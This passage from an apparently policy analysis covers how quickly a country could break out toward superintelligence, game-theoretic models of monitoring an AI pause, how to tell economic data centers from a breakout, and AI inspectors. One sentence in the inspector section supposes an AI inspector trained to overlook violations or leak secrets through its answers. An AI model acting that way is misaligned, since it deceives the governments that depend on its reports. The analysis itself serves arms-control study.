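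The same assumptions give a much less reassuring result for declared data centers, where 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours. The treaty would let these data centers keep running old models under inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this makes the breakout time too short. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They still chose to allow the data centers because this preserves the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

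Better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that continued, the owner of sixteen chips could wait seven years for better methods and then match a 2025 frontier model with less than a year of training, taking about eight years in total instead of 1,980. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The treaty therefore bans much AI research as well as large training runs.

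### Why the formula fails for superintelligence

Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, so the figures in the table are arbitrary. The table shows how much the breakout time depends on that number for a country with the ten million H100-equivalents from the earlier conversion example. The calculation generously assumes that all the chips could work on one training run. The last column also assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the country delays training for as long as that is worthwhile.

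| FLOP needed with today's methods | Time if it trains now | Time if it waits for better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 23 days | 23 days |
| 10³⁰ | 6.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 10³² | 634 years | 6.9 years |

In the first two rows, a converted national stock has far more compute than needed, and almost all of the breakout time would go to research, tests and engineering, which the formula leaves out. In the last two rows, most of the time saved comes from algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The number of chips therefore predicts the breakout time poorly at either end of the table.

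AI systems are also starting to speed up the research. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a short note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. If algorithmic progress also went twice as fast, the FLOP needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

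### Evidence from pretraining loss

OpenAI has published some direct evidence on the pace of progress. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, engineers track the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 0.11 if it was 90 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it measures the same thing on a different scale.

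Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released these figures for OpenAI's models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed them for METR. OpenAI tested thirteen models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code excluded from their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to falling about 14 percent.

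The curve may be steep because AI has begun to speed up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, a one-time catch-up. According to the comment, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem, so a model from around March 2026 benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. By then the company also had much more compute than its pretraining had been using, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

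The data cannot yet settle the question, because the steep part covers only a few models from one company over less than a year. But the ordinary explanation should not reassure a rival much. A developer that combined its unused ideas with its unused chips moved seven times as fast as before, and a government attempting a breakout would try to do the same with a whole country's chips.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response and noted that loss omits reinforcement learning. A country could make large advances through reinforcement learning without any change in its pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to compute alone,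 since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Rivals will not always have even this much information. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A government that had decided on a breakout would have a strong reason to stop its companies from publishing similar figures.

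### Catching up with a paused leader

Because the FLOP requirement is unknown, one alternative is to estimate how long a lagging country needs to reach a level that another country has already reached. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this catch-up time to examine how long an agreement to pause frontier AI could last.

The model measures capability on an index, *F*. At 0, AI automates the engineering work of machine learning. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leading country progresses at the rate

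d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is the country's compute, *x* is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(*F*) measures how much the current AI helps with the research. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold between 0 and 1 and that compute doubles every six months. The square root is the same rule that the earlier conversion example used. At full speed the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and it spends about 15 of those months on the first half of the index.

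The follower's capability, *B*, grows in two ways:

d*B*/d*t* = own research + δ(*F* − *B*)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap, so it helps the follower less as the gap narrows.

Now suppose the leader stops. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed *a*, the gap *G* shrinks according to

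d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

Starting from an initial gap *G*₀, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × exp(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*

The quantity *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at first. With δ at 13.2 percent a month, *T* is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months. A follower six months behind therefore takes a year to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap closes.

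This partly explains why estimates of the American lead can differ. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. The formula gives the same figure for a follower that is six months behind and relies entirely on its own research. Gan's figure is twice as long because Gan assumes the follower relies mostly on diffusion.

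Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project as inputs to the model, then chose the follower's research speed and diffusion rate to match them. In the full version, where the follower's research accelerates, the fitted diffusion rate is 10.6 percent a month and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured either number.

Conversion would shorten the catch-up time by speeding up the follower's own research. In the earlier example, giving one lab most of the national compute made its research 2.4 times as fast. If *a* rises by that factor and diffusion stays the same, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of about seven months instead of twelve.

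### How much monitoring a pause needs

The model's next case is two countries that have agreed to pause. Each prefers a joint pause to an open race, but would do even better by secretly advancing while the other waits. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from the pause, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1.0 from a race. If one country catches the other advancing in time, it restarts its own program and both get the value of a race.

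Suppose monitoring turns up a secret program at an average rate of *m* findings per month of cheating, and the other country has *w* months in which it can still respond. The cheater escapes detection for that long with probability exp(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

exp(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Taking logarithms gives *m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*, so halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed.

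Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 / 0.056, which is about 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the agreement passes the test. But chip factories keep producing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more compute and needs less time to close the same capability gap.

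| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | no |

The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a secret advance would still be technically possible, but its burden on the countries would outweigh what they gain from the pause.

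The catch-up time replaces the breakout time in the warning margin. If the leader needs ten months to detect a secret program and can restart its own at once, its margin is two months at the start of the pause. One year later, if detection still takes ten months, the leader would detect the program about six weeks too late. A treaty that fixed a detection standard at the start would therefore become inadequate even if everyone obeyed it.

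The last workable end date for the pause depends heavily on monitoring costs and restart delays. If the leader needs two months to restart, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the date moves to month 31.8, and if the cost doubles, the countries never agree to pause. If the treaty requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes less risky and more valuable, and the date moves to month 25.5.

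In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without being likely to catch it. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. That is enough to make cheating a losing choice on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. With superintelligence at stake, a rival may not accept that risk. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

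### Rivals that are nearly equal

A leader's head start is most useful against a follower that depends on diffusion. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research, it closes a six-month lag in only 4.4 months after the leader stops. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and on Gan's numbers the two countries would never agree to pause. They could start a pause if monitoring cost half as much, because the minimum catch-up time needed for a pause would fall to about 3.4 months.

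If countries are at exactly the same level, whichever one cheats is immediately ahead, so how long a pause can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a breakout is decisive after it makes as much progress as a full-speed program makes in its first 12 months, the pause can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, no pause is possible.

The United States and China may be closer to equals than the main example implies. In that example, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of its compute. That figure comes from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, not from a count of chips. The older estimates quoted earlier suggest that China has about a fifth as much compute as the United States. By Gan's formula, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute, the same efficiency and no diffusion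 would catch up in about 8.7 months, and the pause could last only about five months. Diffusion would shorten both periods, though Chinese labs may get less research out of each chip.

The assumption that compute doubles every six months errs in the opposite direction. It implies fourfold growth per year, while Epoch AI's recent estimate is 2.5-fold. Using the slower rate in the formula for equal countries moves the end of the pause from month 12.4 to about month 17. The general result holds under both changes, because any growth in compute shortens the catch-up time, but negotiators should not rely heavily on the exact month.

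### The distance from catch-up to superintelligence

A follower that catches up with a paused leader has reached a level where AI can do machine learning engineering, but it is still short of superintelligence, with the whole index ahead of it. In Gan's baseline, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader during the pause. It then loses the benefit of diffusion, and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6.

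In this model, a secret advance is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use its AI for a cyberattack before the leader restarts. This is a large assumption, which Gan states explicitly. If the only thing that matters is whose AI first surpasses human scientists, the follower in the baseline gains little from cheating.

The leader's own speed after the pause is more worrying. It covers the entire index in 3.6 months, which would have taken 18 months before the pause, because three years of doubling every six months have increased its compute 64-fold and its research capacity eightfold. By the same equation, the leader's breakout time to the top of the index falls from 18 months at the start of the pause to 11.2 after one year, 6.5 after two and 3.6 after three. A country can therefore build up latency throughout the pause while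 fully complying with such an agreement.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and writes that there is no evidence to guide the most important ones, which are how much each country values survival and control. The results also change when the game uses the risks from the paper's own scenario, where a race that begins at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the pause can then last only until month 10.4.

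### Proposals for a longer breakout time

Governments could also choose a breakout time and limit AI to match it, as negotiators did with Iran's nuclear program. A proposal from September 2026 would freeze AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, meaning either fully autonomous AI research or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. The limit would change with circumstances. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, for example, the authority in charge might order developers to delete their best model and go back to the previous one.

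The target is longer than Iran's one year mainly to allow for error. If the estimate is too long by a factor of three, a three-year target still leaves one year, whereas a one-year target leaves only four months. A factor of three is not a large margin, given the range in the table of possible FLOP requirements.

The leader needs 18 months to cover the index with the help of new chips it gets along the way. By Gan's progress equation, a country with only the chips it started with would need about 32 months to make the same progress, which is within the target. Freezing the number of chips would also keep the breakout time from shrinking during the pause. But if the country could restart its chip factories as soon as it broke out, the breakout time would be closer to 18 months than to 32.

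The September proposal has an earlier endpoint than the top of Gan's index, so its breakout time from the same starting level would be shorter. The proposal estimated that developers were then only one to two years from fully autonomous AI research at the current pace, so a freeze at the existing frontier would fall short of the target. Meeting it would require deleting the most capable models or giving up chips. Under the square-root rule, giving up chips is an inefficient way to lengthen the breakout time, because doubling it would require giving up three-quarters of them.

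The MIRI treaty has no numerical target for breakout time, but its governing council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up enough capacity for a quick breakout after withdrawing. The treaty would control sales of chip-making equipment more strictly than sales of chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can add to a country's capacity for much longer.

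The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI advance much further before stopping. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

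A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold during the pause, and research capacity would grow 32-fold. Even if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase almost a hundredfold. Plan A would also stop at about the level where Gan's index ends, so the model does not estimate how long the remaining step to superintelligence would take. A country at that level would already have AI that could do the research, which is the case Barnett and Scher considered most dangerous. The pause could last only if monitoring was very cheap and fast, or if the two countries also limited their chips.

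### What a six-week delay is worth

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

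The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still use existing models to test ideas, improve reinforcement learning and prepare the next run, so that run starts later but uses better methods.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it, because the delay recurs with every model. He estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Dario Amodei has proposed as a legal requirement, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

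*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports broadly similar results for superintelligence itself. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

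If these estimates are roughly right, they also matter for deterrence by sabotage. A rival that ruined a large training run might set the run back six weeks but gain only a few days, unless it also disrupted the surrounding research.

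## Telling economic data centers from a breakout

Rivals must notice a breakout before they can respond to it. Inspectors in Iran could look for uranium enriched far beyond civilian needs, but data centers have no equally clear marker. A data center converted from economic use to a breakout would keep the same chips and power lines and do much the same kinds of calculation, so rivals would have to infer the change from indirect signs.

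### What rivals can observe

The table gives rough judgments of what each sign would reveal and how early it would appear.

| Sign | About capacity | About intent | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Size of future sites | Very little | One to two years before a site opens |
| Chip purchases | How much compute a country will have | Very little, unless the buyer hides them | Months before the chips are running |
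| Network design | Whether sites can train one model together | A little | During construction |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working | A little | Days after the work changes |
| Movement of researchers | Whether a project has enough skilled people | A fair amount | Weeks before or after the decision |
| Secrecy | Almost nothing | A fair amount, if it is sudden | Weeks or months after the decision |
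| Loss of customer service | How much compute has changed use | A lot | Hours or days after conversion |
| Results | How good the new models are | A lot | Often near the end |

The earliest signs are mostly signs of computing capacity. Satellites can photograph a data center throughout the two years it takes to build, but a company would build the same thing to sell chatbots. A site's location and any heavy protection may reveal more about its purpose.

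Power use can show that a site's chips have become busier, but a popular new product could also make them busier. The sudden swings in power demand from a giant training run are more distinctive. But the batteries that protect a site's equipment from these swings also hide them from outsiders, and research agents cause much smaller swings.

Very fast fiber links between distant sites suggest that someone plans to train one model across them. Some companies already have such links for commercial reasons, and a breakout that relied on research agents could proceed without them.

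The loss of service to customers is much harder to hide. If a government took 90 percent of national compute, millions of users would notice within hours. The government could take less and still speed up research. In the earlier conversion example, a lab with half of national compute did research 1.8 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times for a lab with 90 percent. With that split, the other companies would lose only a third of their chips and might explain the loss as a shortage, though the lab's own customers would still have to go elsewhere.

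Few people can run a frontier project, and many of them are well known in their field. If dozens of them left competing companies for one employer and stopped attending conferences, foreign intelligence services would probably notice, but they would then have to rule out an ordinary merger or hiring spree.

Secrecy can give a project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Silence is less informative in AI because companies already withhold their best methods from competitors. A sudden change would be more suspicious, for example if OpenAI regularly published its loss figures and then stopped.

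Results are the best evidence of progress, but a project can use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do.

### When states can agree on limits

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies, including firearms, warships, nuclear technology and cyber weapons, to explain why states manage to limit some and not others. Almost all of them also have civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether states can agree on limits depends on two properties of the technology.

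*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is low when the two look alike, when countries develop and deploy them in similar ways, and when they can quickly convert one to the other. States then need more monitoring to catch violations of an agreement. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It is high for a cheap technology with many uses. Inspectors then see a lot that is unrelated to the agreement, so inspections are riskier for the country that admits them.

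| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, at a tolerable risk |
| **Wide use** | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because intelligence services could recognize a battleship by its guns and armor. Nuclear plants are much harder to judge from outside, but inspecting one reveals little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets. They mentioned no risks beyond the nuclear program, and they recognized that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

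Satellites are widely used, and their military uses are hard to distinguish from their civilian ones, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought inspections could reveal too much.

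The pattern fits most of the cases, but a technology having few uses does not guarantee an agreement to limit it. States never agreed to limit early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles, which were also hard to distinguish and had few uses.

### AI compute on both scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. This is a forecast, since their 24 cases include only weapons and the platforms that carry them. Still, commercial and military uses of AI compute are about as hard to tell apart as they could be. The same chips in the same buildings can do either kind of work, and an operator can switch between them within minutes. A superintelligence breakout may be even harder to recognize than a military project, since it could consist of a company doing its existing research several times as fast.

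Integration is also high. Cloud data centers serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an inspector who studied the code on their machines could learn about all three. The code and weights of a leading lab are among the most valuable commercial secrets.

The number of chips is easier to monitor than what they are being used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* calls compute detectable and quantifiable, and an inspector could count chips without reading any code. A limit on a country's total compute would therefore resemble the naval treaties more than a ban on anti-satellite weapons. But a cap on AI chips would also restrict civilian services, whereas the naval treaties did not limit cargo ships.

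For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use them rather than whether states possess them. They accept that this allows a response only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but a country that waited to see the effects of a rival's superintelligence might no longer be able to respond.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 100 large data centers and one of them has begun a breakout. Its rival has a test, based perhaps on power readings and intercepted messages, that catches 90 percent of breakouts and wrongly flags 10 percent of ordinary sites. On average it flags 0.9 breakout sites and 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are right is

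0.9 / (0.9 + 9.9) ≈ 8 percent

And this assumes that a breakout is under way. If the chance of that is only one in ten, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are correct.

A frightened government might still act on the test's alarms. In the main example, the test gives eleven false alarms for each correct one. If the government thinks missing a breakout would be more than eleven times as bad as attacking an innocent site, it would rather attack every flagged site than do nothing.

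It could also test again. The table assumes that each new test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Tests that a site must fail | Breakout sites flagged | Ordinary sites flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.9 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 88% |

Three tests make an alarm fairly trustworthy, but they miss more than a quarter of breakouts. They also take time, and if each took a month, the third result would arrive more than halfway through a five-month breakout. The tests are unlikely to be independent, because a company preparing a big new product might use more power, hire researchers and become more secretive all at once, and fail all three.

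A national conversion should be easier to detect than a breakout at one site, because it changes many sites together. With no breakout, the test flags about 10 of the 100 sites, give or take 3. If the government converts 50 sites, the test flags about 50. If it converts only 10, the test flags about 18, and that many would be flagged by chance only about 1 percent of the time. As before, the weakness is that ordinary sites can also change together, for instance when several companies start training on a new generation of chips.

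### The observability critique

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that misjudging a rival's AI progress could undermine MAIM, the proposed standoff based on threats of sabotage. If American analysts saw China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a breakout, the result could be an unprovoked attack. They might also overlook a new model design that put China ahead, leaving a real breakout unopposed.

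The commentary identifies four problems. Chips and data centers are incomplete measures of progress because algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data also matter. Progress may come too fast for rivals to detect and stop it. Research is spread across many labs and sites, which strains the resources of intelligence services. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring can raise tensions. Governments may also spread false information to make their own programs look less advanced.

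The commentary's main example of the first problem is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because DeepSeek had built it with much less infrastructure than American developers were using. R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released the previous year, so the episode shows that intelligence services can miss a rival catching up. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a rival pulling far ahead, which would probably also take a lot of compute.

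Speed is a more serious problem. If each country believes the other could finish a breakout before anyone noticed, both have a reason to strike on weak evidence. Each may also fear that the other will strike first for the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to MAIM's critics partly answers this. If a recursion takes months to years, as they expect, rivals could run more tests and would have fewer false alarms. Their argument that deterrence can work without an exact threshold helps less, because analysts need to know what they are testing for.

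According to AI Frontiers, security at American labs is lax, while Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to a government with few limits on surveillance. The United States might therefore take longer to detect a Chinese breakout than China would to detect an American one. China's smaller stock of compute should partly offset this disadvantage by slowing a Chinese breakout.

### Declared sites, chip counts and workload records

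An agreement could make some of these signs easier to interpret. If both countries had to declare every large AI data center, a rival that found an undeclared one would have evidence of a violation without having to guess what the site was for.

Chip counts help to find hidden sites. Inspectors would compare the number of chips at declared sites with the number that factories had sold, allowing for breakage and retirement. But in a country with ten million H100-equivalents, a 5 percent error could hide 500,000 of them. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, those would need about 400 megawatts. Satellites could probably find a single site that large but might miss fifty small ones. A country could also rent compute abroad.

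Neither measure shows what the chips at declared sites are doing, which is the main question in a conversion. Workload records could help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check for the notification before providing the machines. The board also thinks outsiders can verify how much compute goes to training and how much to inference, now or soon.

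The reported split between training and inference would expose a giant training run at a site whose operator claimed to serve customers. But research agents and much of reinforcement learning also run as inference, so a breakout could use most of a country's compute without changing the reported split much.

The brief also mentions tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips. These could reveal the heavy, regular traffic of a training run, but they cannot show what a calculation is for. Measuring the traffic that leaves the building would not help much either. The hypothetical data center described earlier, with 100,000 chips, wrote two million tokens a second. At about four bytes of text per token, that is

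2,000,000 × 4 bytes = 8 megabytes per second

or 64 megabits, which many home internet connections can carry. A site that had stopped serving customers could easily fake that much traffic. Faking the customers themselves would be harder, and a rival could check by opening accounts and using the service.

Human sources can supply some of the missing information about intent. The brief lists whistleblower protection among its four routes to verification, alongside audits, software records and hardware. An engineer who loses access to half of a company's chips could report a change that a power meter cannot detect. Legal protection would do little for whistleblowers in a country that treated such disclosures as treason.

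### AI systems as inspectors

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes AI inspectors that would examine a rival's project and report whether it was acceptable, without revealing what they had seen.

The basic method exists on a small scale. Recent chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both reviewed, keep their data private from each other, and learn only the result. The inspected country could supply its training code and activity logs, and the AI inspector could return a yes or no. One answer per site each month would total 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, a year for 100 sites. That is far too little to convey a model or a detailed training method.

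The host country would still control what the AI inspector saw. It could provide logs from a harmless project while running something else on the chips, so the inspector would need tamper-resistant hardware to confirm that the logs matched what the chips ran. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector, but either might suspect the other of training it to ignore certain violations or leak secrets through its answers.

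AI Frontiers objected in 2025 that AI inspection tools did not exist and might arrive only after AI had passed the dangerous thresholds. AI systems have since become much better at reading code, but the hardware is still a problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. Building verification more deeply into new chips might work better, but developing and widely installing them would take a few years. Experts disagree about whether rivals could rely on such hardware, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. If both countries built and guarded a data center together, they would need to trust the chips less, but this would suit a few sensitive projects better than a whole national industry.

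### What inspection gives away

Vaynman and Volpe's argument builds on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Each state needs enough access to see whether the other is complying, but it can also use that access to learn how to attack the other. If every arrangement that gives enough assurance also exposes too much, the two states may reject an agreement even though both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

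An inspector who confirms that a data center is running as declared may also learn where its power and cooling are vulnerable. A country planning sabotage would want that information, and under MAIM both sides are supposed to keep sabotage ready as an option.

Inspections could also spread methods. In Li Gan's model of a paused leader, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up and relies mostly on diffusion. If leaks from inspections raised the diffusion rate by half, the catch-up time would fall to a little under 10 months under the simple version of the formula. Inspections would then have to speed up detection by more than two months to preserve the leader's warning margin.

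*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that solving one of these problems can worsen another. For example, better AI analysis of detailed power records would let inspectors detect smaller violations, but it might also reveal the size of a secret model or how its developers trained it. The inspected country might respond by releasing only daily totals, which would leave more uncertainty about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could then use that uncertainty to demand more access.

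Daley considers a fairly modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The agreement would provide warning without limiting anyone's AI. But a breakout based on research agents and many small experiments might never include a run large enough to declare.

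How much uncertainty to accept would remain a political decision. In early 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. To verify a test ban, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

In the false-alarm example, three visits to randomly chosen flagged sites would give inspectors about a one in four chance of reaching the breakout, and seven visits would raise that to about 60 percent. Each extra visit also gives the inspecting country another look inside a site that is probably innocent.

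Daley assumes that both countries value warning more than surprise. This is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI could be permanent, the trailing country would still want warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it. A government that believes superintelligence would bring lasting dominance has the strongest motive to attempt a breakout and probably the least reason to join such an agreement.

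### What the Trump–Xi summit settled

The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington did not establish any monitoring of AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses that term for AI of any kind.

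In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left unclear who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident and what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. This would be a particular danger under MAIM, because a training run that failed by accident could look like sabotage.

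Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI, but not how fast either country develops it.

The incident channel could still reduce the danger of false alarms by letting a worried government ask the other whether it has begun a breakout. An innocent country could deny it and volunteer some evidence, but a country in the middle of a breakout would also deny it, and the two governments have not agreed on any way to check the denial.

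## What location and hardening signal

A government that cannot check a rival's denials can still see where the rival builds its data centers and how heavily it protects them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that countries build the largest AI data centers far from cities and without fortifications.

"Superintelligence Strategy" models its first rule, remote siting, on the missile silo. The Cold War superpowers put silos and command posts in thinly populated areas so that an attack on them would kill fewer civilians. A remote data center would likewise keep cities out of danger if a rival bombed it. Remote siting also makes MAIM's threat of sabotage more believable, because a government might not dare to bomb a building in a suburb. But it makes a mistaken strike easier to order too.

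### The cost of burying a data center

A government in a hurry to break out would not start by burying its data centers, because the delay would reduce their share of world compute. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that burying a large data center would make construction take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars. An American data center takes about two years to build, so a buried one would take six to ten. If it opened four years late with the same power supply, world compute would have grown 39-fold in those four years at recent rates, while chips would do about 2.4 times as much computing per watt. The site would then have a sixteenth of the share of world compute that it would have had on time.

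A Kansas bunker builder cited in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gives lower figures. The builder estimates that underground construction costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost above ground, and takes more than three years. That price excludes power, cooling and servers, and most of the builder's clients want something smaller than a city block.

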